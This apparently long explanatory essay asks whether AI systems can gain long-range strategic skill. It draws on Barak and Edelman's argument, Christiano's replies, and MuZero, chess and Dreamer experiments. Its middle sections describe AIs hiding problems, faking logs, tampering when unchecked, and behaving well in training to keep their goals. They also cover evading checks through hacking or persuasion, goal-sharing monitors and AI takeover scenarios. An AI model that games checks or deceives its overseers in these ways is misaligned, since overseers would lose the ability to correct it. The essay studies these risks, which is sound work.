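If this view is correct, people who worry about AI systems with dangerous strategic skill should pay more attention to how well those systems predict than to the length of their training tasks. Shah took some comfort from the one-week limit, since he thought it natural for models trained this way to learn to seek short-term rewards rather than develop ambitious long-range goals. His argument about the goals AI systems will develop is less reassuring about their abilities, because a system could learn from text and historical records how governments and markets behave over years, and then search for plans that exploit that behavior.

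The sign to look for would be rising accuracy on long-range questions about people and institutions, especially about the effects of actions nobody has taken yet. Accuracy could improve without any more long-horizon reward data. Companies also have commercial reasons to pursue it, since a model that predicts how competitors will respond to a price cut is worth a lot of money.

An average forecasting score might not reveal that an AI is dangerous. The participant who called the world model the bottleneck also thought that an AI with a few good long-range estimates could find effective strategies while still failing at things people find easy. Their deliberately unrealistic example was an AI that can't hold a conversation but can carry out a sophisticated covert plan for world domination. Evaluators would therefore have to separately test the predictions that matter most for gaining power,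 such as how officials respond to threats or how long a company takes to notice a break-in.

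## The case that long-range planning has limited returns

An AI system that could predict governments and markets years ahead would be dangerous, but it may be impossible to build. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, argued in a 2022 essay that planning beyond a certain horizon brings no further benefit. They say the essay fits Barak's views better than Edelman's, and they consider its claims more likely true than false. If they are right, a system could gain little long-range strategic skill from outcome feedback, search or extended reasoning.

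They argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own take power from people. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that some systems will plan over years. But they doubt that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They argue that the scenario depends on this claim, because an AI trying to take over would face people with very capable short-term AI on their side. By short-term AI they mean systems whose work people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.

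### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Barak and Edelman draw a curve, which they call a cartoon, of how well anyone can predict an event and how much skill that takes. As the horizon grows, even the best possible forecast gets worse, and making it takes more skill and data. Eventually the system becomes unpredictable, and the best forecast is a simple rule that anyone can apply, such as assuming that the next decade will resemble the last. Intelligence therefore helps most at intermediate horizons. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless.

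A clerk at the scanner firm can predict tomorrow's orders from today's. Predicting how rivals will respond to a price cut within a year takes a good analyst. The analyst may do no better than the clerk at predicting which firm will lead the market in 15 years.

The curve has no units, so the firm can't use it to work out where its own five-year decision falls. If the scanner market becomes unpredictable after two years, the price plan is a gamble however skilled the planner is. If the market stays predictable for 20 years, the whole decision falls in the range where skill helps. Barak and Edelman support the curve's general shape with weather and economic forecasts, but they have no measurements for business strategy.

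### The AI CEO and the AI advisor

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, an AI advisor simulates the effects of decisions and may suggest some, but it has to explain each suggestion by a measure that people understand. In their example, the advisor suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which is also the scanner firm's price plan. People make the decision and judge the results.

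An AI CEO might choose a strategy whose merits nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The individual steps need not make measurable progress, and the company would benefit only if it completed the strategy, so the board would have to follow the AI blindly.

Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that long-range strategies work outside games, and they attribute this to chance events that keep upsetting the plans. If a plan depends on ten replies from rivals and the AI predicts each with 80% accuracy, the chance that all ten go as expected is about 11%. This is a strong argument against rigid plans, but any competent CEO changes the plan after a surprise, and an AI could do the same.

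They also consider an AI CEO with superhuman "gut feeling", whose decisions pay off for reasons it can't explain. They can't rule this out, but they find no support for it in the successes of deep learning. They add that the intuitions of great CEOs are often about priorities, such as putting market share ahead of short-term profit, rather than about particular decisions.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman consider the relevant competition to be between a firm with a human CEO, AI engineers and AI advisors, and a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that short-term AI would simply scale up human abilities, because people would have to tell their systems exactly what to achieve. Barak replied that this is feasible in computer security, where people already catalogue and score vulnerabilities and can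 test whether an attack works. Kosoy then asked how anyone would verify that a defence against biological attack is foolproof.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also look at who leads companies and countries today. They use Swedish army entrance tests, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations. The last column below converts the average scores into ranks, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

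| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) | Share of men scoring lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 | 66% |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 | 73% |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 | 80% |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 | 73% |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 | 76% |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 | 82% |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 | 84% |
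| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 | 88% |

CEOs of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on average. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They doubt that firms are simply failing to hire cleverer CEOs, given how much firms pay their current ones.

Christiano considered this the weakest point of the essay. He pointed out that good CEOs are quite smart, even if not the very smartest, that they draw on a huge amount of experience, and that companies don't always choose the best person. He also argued that the many kinds of cognitive ability are only modestly correlated, so people who are exceptional at one are rarely exceptional at another.

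Some arithmetic supports his last point. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.3 with skill at running a company. Executives in the top 0.1% for that skill are about three standard deviations above the mean, so they would score only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the test. The large-firm CEOs are at 0.85, so the Swedish figures are consistent with large firms hiring the very best leaders.

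A correlation of 0.3 would also mean that the test accounts for only 9% of the variation in leadership skill, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that leadership depends mostly on other things. But an AI may have some of those things too. For example, it could draw on the recorded experience of thousands of executives. Average scores in the table also rise with firm size, which suggests that ability matters at least somewhat in the biggest jobs.

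The essay's division of jobs into short-term and long-term is also questionable. It treats scientists as short-term workers because others can judge a paper on its own merits. One reader objected that when the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, it was far from obvious that the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman didn't complete the proof until long afterward.

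### Wealth doesn't settle down

Kosoy thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the possible states stay within fixed bounds and the system settles into the same overall pattern wherever it started, so information about the starting point is eventually lost. She argued that wealth and technology have no such bounds on any relevant scale. They have kept growing for a long time, and humanity is far from the limits that physics must eventually impose. An early advantage may therefore last or grow.

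Suppose two firms typically grow by 10% and 15% a year, and independent shocks push each of them up or down by about 10% a year. The faster-growing firm has about a 62% chance of being ahead after one year, 76% after five years and 92% after 20. The typical error in predicting either firm's size also grows, from about 10% after one year to more than 50% after 20. A planner who looks further ahead could therefore be more confident about which firm will be larger, even though their forecasts of each firm's size are less accurate.

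Barak replied on the Alignment Forum that the future has a predictable part, which simple rules capture best, and a chaotic part, which is noise over the long run. Complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should work better in the long run. In the example, the simple rule is to choose the plan with the higher growth rate. Applying it takes no exceptional skill once the growth rates are known, but the scanner firm doesn't know whether the price plan or the product plan would grow faster.

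Kosoy answered that the world contains processes on many timescales, and that the state a fast process settles into helps steer the slower ones. A planner can therefore work back from the slow processes to what to do now. The scanner firm could start with the share of hospitals that use its machines and work back to the prices that would raise it. That share changes slowly if hospitals keep a scanner for ten years or so. This might give a skilled planner an advantage even if they cannot predict individual events years ahead.

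### Good policies without good forecasts

Barak and Edelman's argument is about prediction, but the firm needs to make a good choice. Even if nobody can predict distant events, some policies may cope with surprises better than others.

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Nobody can predict the 80th toss with more than 60% accuracy. If she bets 20% of her money on heads each time, she will typically end up with about 7.5 times what she started with. If she bets half of it each time, she will typically lose about 97% of her starting money. Both policies use the same forecast, but only the first leaves her enough money to recover from a normal run of bad luck.

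The scanner firm could similarly keep enough cash for two bad years, sign contracts it can leave, and try the price cut in one region first. It could do all this without knowing what rivals will do in year four. These precautions matter a great deal because even a small risk of ruin at each step adds up over a long plan. Unpredictability makes them more valuable, so the first claim does not support the second.

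Barak and Edelman could reply that good precautions are usually simple and well known. The rule for the best bet on the coin fits on one line, and a human board could follow it with help from an AI advisor. But the coin's odds are known and fixed, while the firm has to estimate odds that its rivals change. Every krona it keeps in reserve is also one it can't spend on the new scanner. We don't know how much better a very capable AI would be at such trade-offs than a competent board, and we can't tell from the essay's curve.

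An AI could also outperform the board without better foresight if it responded to each surprise within an hour while the board waited for its next meeting. In Barak and Edelman's scenario the board has fast AI help too, so any advantage from speed depends largely on how much time people lose by insisting on explanations before they act.

In the discussion, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures can't explain it. An AI that gained more money, computing power and allies every quarter would not be following such a strategy. It could become very powerful without elaborate long-range planning, although people could see its gains and try to stop it.

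### How short tasks can lead to long-term goals

Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks will reliably produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal correlates with success on the tasks. Their example is a language model that keeps writing "blah". The first few repetitions would be bad predictions, but after ten, the next "blah" is almost certain, so the model could earn an excellent total score by writing nothing else. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

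Christiano's main reply was that developers could accidentally train an AI to pursue longer-term goals. *Mechanism 1*, his comment on the essay, compares training an AI programmer by reading its code and explanations with training it by running the code and seeing what happens. He expected running the code to work better, especially once the AI is a better programmer than its judges. But this method also rewards the AI for hiding problems. In his example of the faked logs, late corrections could extend the time horizon of the AI's goal from an hour to weeks.

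He compared this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its test instead of the intended skill. Suppose 95 of 100 versions of an AI pursue only first-hour goals and tamper whenever it helps, while five have long-term goals and behave well because they expect a later check. If each round of correction halves the weight of the tamperers relative to the rest, the five with long-term goals hold most of the remaining weight after five rounds. An honest version would survive just as well, and developers could not tell it from those five by its results.

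An AI with weak long-range foresight could still pose a safety risk. It only has to expect that somebody may check its work later, and it can use short-term skills such as hacking and persuasion to make sure the check finds nothing. Christiano thought that human-level long-range planning would be enough for this. He warned that if developers keep fixing every failure they can detect and reverse, the remaining failures may be ones they can't detect or can't reverse.

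He also described a second route, which requires even less foresight. An AI that happens to have some long-term goal could do well in training to keep training from changing it. He estimated perhaps a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem that arises early enough to matter and resists simple fixes. Another participant found the scenario plausible but thought that predictions about which goals training favours were probably very inaccurate.

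Barak's answer was to divide the work. One AI would write the code and another would test it, each with its own measurable objective. Developers might stop training them once they were in use. Christiano was fairly optimistic about such arrangements but unsure how far they would scale. He compared them to laypeople supervising senior engineers who are building Amazon but care only about looking good that day.

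Another option is to avoid training on late results. On AXRP (2025), David Lindner described MONA, a method in which an overseer rewards each step by how good its long-term effects are likely to be, and later outcomes don't change that reward. This removes the incentive to set up a trick that earns reward many steps later, though the AI may still cheat within a single step. The AI loses whatever it could have learned from long-term outcomes. If Barak and Edelman are right that long-range planning has limited returns, that loss is small, which makes short-horizon training more attractive.

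### Barak's later views

Barak, who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, has come to expect very capable AI soon. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory, he predicted that AI would reach "AGI level" in technical capabilities within two to four years. He still doubted that intelligence is what limits attackers, and argued that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. As an example, he wrote that North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but that it is a pariah state today.

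He also said that many large attacks, including Pearl Harbor, might never have happened if the attackers had been better at calculating the outcome. This conflicts slightly with the 2022 essay, since it implies that better foresight would have helped Japan a lot in 1941.

Later that year, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak discussed measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete half the time. Barak assumed that this length doubles every six months, and suggested that past some threshold an AI might simulate any team of people working for any length of time. He noted that people already split long projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a quarter, and he believed that even Andrew Wiles had broken his seven years of work on Fermat's last theorem into intermediate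 results.

That is a much bolder view of how much work AI can do, but it is compatible with his doubts about foresight. A month-long project can still have a result that anyone can check, and METR (2026) lists well-defined tasks as one way its benchmarks differ from real work. An AI that could replace any human team would presumably match a human CEO, and the 2022 essay denied only that an AI would do much better.

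His view of the risk has become more guarded. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, though he was reassured to see no very significant scheming or collusion between models. In July 2026 he discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which increasingly capable systems eventually take over. A reader's comment on *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* quotes him as writing that nobody can fully rule this out yet, but that lessons from the last few years make him think it less likely and that there should be warning signs.

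Barak's view of foresight has changed little. In 2026 he advised safety researchers to look for measurable impact within a few years at most, because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain". He also said he would worry if models pursued the same persistent long-term goals whatever job they were given. Developers now use copies of a model to monitor one another, and he pointed out that a hundred monitors would be useless if they all shared a goal with the model they were watching.

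## How much search adds without trained judgement

Games are a good place to measure what search contributes to strategic skill, though they can't show how far ahead a market is predictable. Researchers can switch off a game-playing system's search, or let it search for longer, and see how its results change. If planning could replace training on long-term outcomes, a system with a good model of the game but poor trained judgement should play well once it searches enough.

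Much of the evidence comes from MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

### How MuZero chooses a move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions. The first, *h*, turns recent observations *o*, such as the last eight positions on a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state:

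s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The second, *g*, is the world model. From a hidden state and a possible action *a*, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, where *k* counts the imagined steps:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The third, *f*, supplies a policy *p* and a value *v* for any hidden state:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's hidden states only have to contain the information needed to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the system never has to predict what the board or screen will look like.

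To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined continuations from the current position. In board games it does this in 800 rounds, or simulations. In each one it walks down the tree, and at every position *s* it takes the action with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Q(s,a)* is the average value the search has found after action *a*. *P(s,a)* is the probability the policy assigns to *a*, *N(s,a)* is how often the search has tried it, *N(s)* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is about 1.25. When the search reaches an untried action, *g* predicts the result and *f* estimates its value. MuZero then averages that value into the *Q* of every action on the path. After the last simulation, it picks a move, favouring those it tried most often.

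The policy strongly influences which moves the search tries. Suppose the best move so far has an average value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy gives another move a probability of 1%. An untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, so its score comes entirely from the second term. That term reaches only about 0.37 after 800 simulations, so the search never tries the move, however good it is. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the policy so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves.

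### Where real results enter

MuZero learns from games that it has played with the help of this search. It takes a position from a stored game, runs its model forward five steps using the actions it really took, and corrects three predictions at each step. It moves the predicted reward towards the reward it observed, and the policy towards the share of simulations that the search spent on each action. It moves the value towards this target:

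zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The *u* terms are rewards MuZero actually received, and *ν* is the value its search estimated *n* steps later. For Atari games, *n* is 10 and γ is 0.997. If MuZero scores 100 points on the third of the ten steps and its search estimates a value of 2,000 after the tenth, the target is about 99 + 1,941 = 2,040. Most of that is an estimate, but the estimate is also based on rewards from earlier play.

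In board games, MuZero does not discount rewards and receives none before the end, and *n* extends to the last move. The target is therefore the final result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If MuZero wins a game after 80 moves, training moves its value estimate for the opening position towards +1.

MuZero combines planning with outcome feedback. It simulates moves only inside the search, while the games it learns from follow the real rules to a real result. For each Atari game, MuZero used 20 billion frames of experience, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed.

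MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of precise moves before earning any points. Human testers averaged about 4,750, and R2D2, an earlier system that does not plan, scored about 2,060. MuZero also scored zero in Pitfall, another game where points are hard to find. Byrnes remarked that MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Something similar can happen when rewards exist but the system never reaches one.

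AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used the exact rules in its search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero receives the legal moves only for the current position in the actual game, and has to learn the rest. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. A learned model can therefore replace known rules, at least in a closed world where the system can play any number of games.

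AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but still had to learn from the results of games, because the rules specify where a bishop can go but not whether getting it there is worth a pawn. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same training method in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's policy learns from how often the search visited each move, and its value function learns from who won.

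Trained judgement can make up for a great deal of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish without losing a game. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many. Stockfish at the time scored positions with formulas written by people. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess knowledge of the people who designed such formulas had come to limit how well these engines could play.

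### Switching search off

Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search in MuZero by switching them on one at a time. They tested it on eight tasks: three video games, three control tasks with simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

| How the agent used the model | Median strength |
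|---|---|
| Looking one step ahead to improve the policy | 46.7% |
| Deep search to improve the policy | 68.5% |
| Deep search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and deep search to choose actions at test time | 100% |

About four fifths of the improvement over one-step planning came from search during training. Search finds somewhat better moves than the policy would, the policy learns to imitate them, and the next search starts from a better policy. Search also leads the agent into situations that are more useful to learn from. By the end of training, the policy has learned most of what search could find, and the agent plays nearly as well without search.

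In a related test with already trained agents, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points over no search. But with 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the agents' median score was 4.7 points lower than with their usual amount of search, probably because errors in the learned model build up along imagined paths. However, replacing the model with an exact simulator raised scores by only about 2 points over the usual setup, so model errors were not the main limit on the agents' performance.

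A third test, by Hamrick and colleagues, came closest to search without trained judgement. It replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper and ignores the policy. Performance fell sharply, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, an agent that took the available move with the highest value did much worse than one that followed its policy without looking ahead.

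The simulator made no mistakes, so the problem was the value function. It had learned from situations that the policy tends to reach and was unreliable in others, which breadth-first search also explored. The scanner firm, for example, might have one familiar plan with a true value of 60 and four unfamiliar ones worth 40 each. If it values the familiar plan correctly but its estimates for the others have random errors with a standard deviation of 20, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the worse plans looks better than the familiar one. With 20 unfamiliar plans, the chance is about 97%. Considering more options therefore makes the firm's decision worse unless something first removes the options it can't judge.

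Search at test time did little in most of the tasks behind these medians, but it was crucial in Go, the only one with an opponent who plans. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the same contrast. In Go, MuZero kept improving as they raised its search time from 0.1 to 10 seconds a move, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which was given the exact rules. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. A firm in a price war is arguably more like a Go player than like a simulated cheetah learning to run, so search could help it a lot if it had a value function and a model as good as MuZero's are for Go. MuZero learned those by playing an enormous number of complete games.

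### Actions the model has rarely seen

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines the learned model itself. MuZero's training aims for value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it predicts the value of each one correctly, whatever else it gets wrong or leaves out. For example, a model of the scanner market could ignore the weather and still be value-equivalent, as long as it correctly forecast the profit from each of the firm's possible plans.

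To find the best plan by search, the firm needs a model that is right about every plan it might consider. But MuZero's model learns from what MuZero has done, so it has little information about plans that MuZero would never follow.

He et al. trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for short series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead but got worse further ahead, even when the agent followed its own policy. They were also worse for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would perform. An agent with such a model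 can still miss a good plan however deeply it searches, because the model mispredicts the plan's rewards.

To test the learned model on its own, He and colleagues removed the value function and instead estimated the value of positions by playing random moves inside the model. Search without the policy had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When search also used the policy, it beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout it never beat the policy alone.

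This is a harsher test than normal play, where MuZero has its value function, and where search clearly helped in all three games. The comparison suggests that much of that help came from the value function rather than the model. It also shows that the policy, besides saving time, keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts most accurately.

A search that stays close to familiar actions is fairly safe, but it will probably not discover a strategy that differs much from anything in its training. If a firm relaxes the restriction to look for something new, it relies on the model where its predictions are least reliable. MuZero can avoid this problem by trying new moves in real games and learning from the results, but each such trial would take the scanner firm years.

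### New levels and new tasks

Many of these tests used the same game for training and testing, which may understate the value of planning. People usually want a world model for situations where habits don't work. Hamrick and colleagues briefly tested this by training agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and moving them to new ones. Planning helped slightly with the learned model and somewhat more with an exact simulator. But even with the simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes.

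Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) got more encouraging results in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate any number of levels. On levels the agents had never seen, a system without a model scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a learned model without using it to plan raised the score to 0.45, and the full MuZero system, which also plans with the model, scored 0.50. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came from learning to predict, which improved the system's representation of the game, and the rest came from planning.

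The score rose further when the agents also learned from self-supervision, in which a system predicts parts of its own data and needs no rewards. Training MuZero to reconstruct the images on the screen raised its score to 0.57, and training it instead to predict its own later hidden states raised it to 0.64. Anand and colleagues found that the original model kept track of things like the player's position less well than a model that also learned to reconstruct the screen. Apparently, it had learned too little about how the games work from rewards alone. The variety of training levels also mattered, since self-supervision hardly helped agents that had trained on only ten.

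New goals were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues also trained agents on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but in only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. Planning helped, since the system without it succeeded in only 6.8% of attempts at the new tasks. It helped less after training on 45 tasks, when the success rates on new tasks were 17.7% with planning and 10.8% without. Self-supervision made almost no difference in either case.

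The new tasks used the same robot arm and physics and changed only the rewards. Anand and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model had learned mainly what mattered for the old tasks. If so, a planner would be less able to rescore its old rollouts when its goals change. For example, if the scanner firm's model had learned only to predict profit, it might not represent market share at all.

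Of these results, the ones on self-supervision most favour planning without outcome feedback, because a firm has plenty of data to predict long before it knows whether its strategy has worked. However, the Procgen agents also received rewards throughout training. The experiment shows that predictive learning helps when added to outcome feedback, but it did not test how well an agent would do with predictive learning alone.

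### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had versions at different stages of training play on the 9×9 board, searching between 1 and 512 positions per move.

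Training a player with ten times as much computation let it reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. A player that needed to search 225 positions per move could thus play as well by searching only one after 100 times as much training. Jones was surprised that one kind of computation could replace the other so easily, because he had thought computation was much easier to provide during play than in training. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

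At this rate, more training is worthwhile only for a system that will make many decisions. If training costs one million dollars, ten times as much training costs nine million more and cuts the later cost of search by 14/15, so it pays off only if search would otherwise cost more than about 9.6 million dollars. A chess program that plays millions of games may well need that much search, but a firm with one five-year decision never would, so the firm should spend its computing budget on search.

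But Jones's trade-off is between two uses of computing power, and the firm is short of results. In Hex, more computing power also produces more results to learn from, because a computer can play a complete game in a fraction of a second and always knows who won. It can't produce more five-year results for the firm. The trade-off also doesn't show how much search helps an untrained player, since every player Jones measured had learned from finished games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar link between training compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, where a computer can also generate results quickly.

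### Strong chess without search

If a policy can absorb what search finds, it should be able to play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after any legal move. During a game, it scores each move and plays the highest-scoring one, without considering the opponent's reply.

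The network was rated 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which put it among grandmasters there. Memory can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings run well above those from human tournaments and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

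The transformer's skill depended on earlier search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move, 15.3 billion in all. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds each time, or about 24 years of computing in total. Stockfish's evaluation network had itself learned from the scores of an earlier version, which used rules of thumb that people had developed over many years of playing and studying chess. The transformer didn't have to learn from game results because it could use evaluations built on what others had learned from them.

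Even so, it did not match its teacher. Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711 in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held between programs, about 410 points higher. On the Elo scale used in chess, that means the network would score about 9% against it. The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search:

| System | Policy only | Value function only | With search (400 simulations) |
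|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added about 480 rating points to AlphaZero's value function and 440 to Leela's, enough for each to score more than 90% against itself without search. But Leela's value function without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so better judgement added nearly as much as search did.

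The network that never searched also had trouble finishing games. In winning positions it often gave several moves nearly the same top score, switched between ways of winning and sometimes failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. A system like this may correctly rate its position as good at each moment without following any plan, which would be a problem for a firm whose strategy only works if carried through to the end.

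Later work has produced better players of this kind, but they also learned from a system that searches. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. When the network played its policy's first choice, it was rated 2374, 75 points above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. When it replaced an older network in the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points and then won tournaments ahead of Stockfish. The best engines still use search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish and Leela at 3652 and 3444 in an April 2026 ranking of chess engines.

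Search helps a player with weak judgement much less. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports chess tests in which search improved both a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a simple scoring formula. But even with search, the policy drew only 0.1% to 0.5% of its games against Stockfish.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to make the Chessformer network stronger than its teacher by having it play against itself without search and learn from wins and losses. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a large set of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, and played about as well as before or slightly better. In nearly all the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the right move second or third. It learned nothing about winning moves it had originally given less than about a 5% chance. As in MuZero's search, the policy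 must give a good move some initial support before the system can discover that the move is good.

They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. It became the best puzzle-solver in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in full games, so it would score about 18% against an opponent as strong as the original. This suggests that a system trained on short tasks with clear answers may not do well at long ones. A puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a real game don't, and a player who always looks for one will take bad risks. Because the network was already strong before the puzzle training, the result shows that narrow training can damage long-range judgement, but not that short tasks can never help to build it.

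### What search can replace

Search can reduce the amount of real experience a system needs. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a version of MuZero that searches its old games again with its latest network, which gives it better training targets from the same results. With 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of play, its median score was 731% of the human level. The best earlier system without a model had reached 431% with the same amount of play. The original MuZero reached 2,041% but used 100 times as much experience.

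A firm could do something similar. As its model of the market improved, it could go back to records of old price wars, use the model to work out what each company should have done, and train its policy on those answers. This would let the firm learn more from the few results it has, although it would still need to check the model's predictions about moves nobody made.

Search can also replace experience of the exact situation. AlphaZero can find a good move in a position that has never occurred, and the scanner firm doesn't need to have faced this choice between a price plan and a product plan before. But AlphaZero relies on a value function trained on millions of other games to estimate how such positions tend to end. The firm's search has to stop a year or two into either plan, and the firm would need a comparable way to judge the position it expects to be in by then.

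The systems in these experiments got that judgement from their own finished games, from an engine, or indirectly from human players, rather than from search alone. The experiments therefore count against the strong claim that a system can plan well over long periods with only short-range knowledge and enough computing power. They don't refute Byrnes's argument about human planners, who bring far more general knowledge to a new problem than MuZero does. A language model might have some of this knowledge from text, and could perhaps use it as a policy and a value function for plans it has never carried out.

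The experiments better support the weaker claim that a system can combine a moderate amount of long-range data with a lot of planning. If the firm has decent judgement about which plans are sensible and what a strong market position is worth, search should help it choose among combinations of familiar moves, such as when to cut prices and in which regions. Search would be much less reliable for a strategy that no firm has tried. A high predicted profit could then come from a real opportunity or from a mistake in the model, and the firm could not find out which by searching more with the same model.

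## Learning inside a simulated world

The game-playing systems learned their value functions from real games, but the scanner firm could instead let a policy practise on a simulated market. The idea goes back at least to Sutton's Dyna system of 1990, which trained on a mixture of real and simulated experience. The Dreamer systems have developed it furthest in video games.

### How Dreamer practises

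Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version, Dreamer 3. It has a world model, a policy and a value function, and its training repeats four steps:

1. The policy plays the real game, and the system stores what happens.
2. The world model learns from the stored play to predict what the system will observe next, the reward, and whether the attempt is over.
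3. Starting from stored moments, the policy and the world model generate rollouts of about 15 steps, with a predicted reward at each step.
4. The value function learns from these rollouts, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to more predicted reward than the value function had expected.

Dreamer 3's policy picks actions directly during play, whereas MuZero searches before each move. Dreamer's world model also learns to reconstruct what the system observes. In tests on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this kind of learning, which needs no rewards.

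### How a distant reward travels back

Fifteen steps of Minecraft last three quarters of a second, while an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer partly bridges this gap with temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later estimate, without waiting for the final result. The formula that Denrell and colleagues used for their model firm makes the same kind of correction one step at a time.

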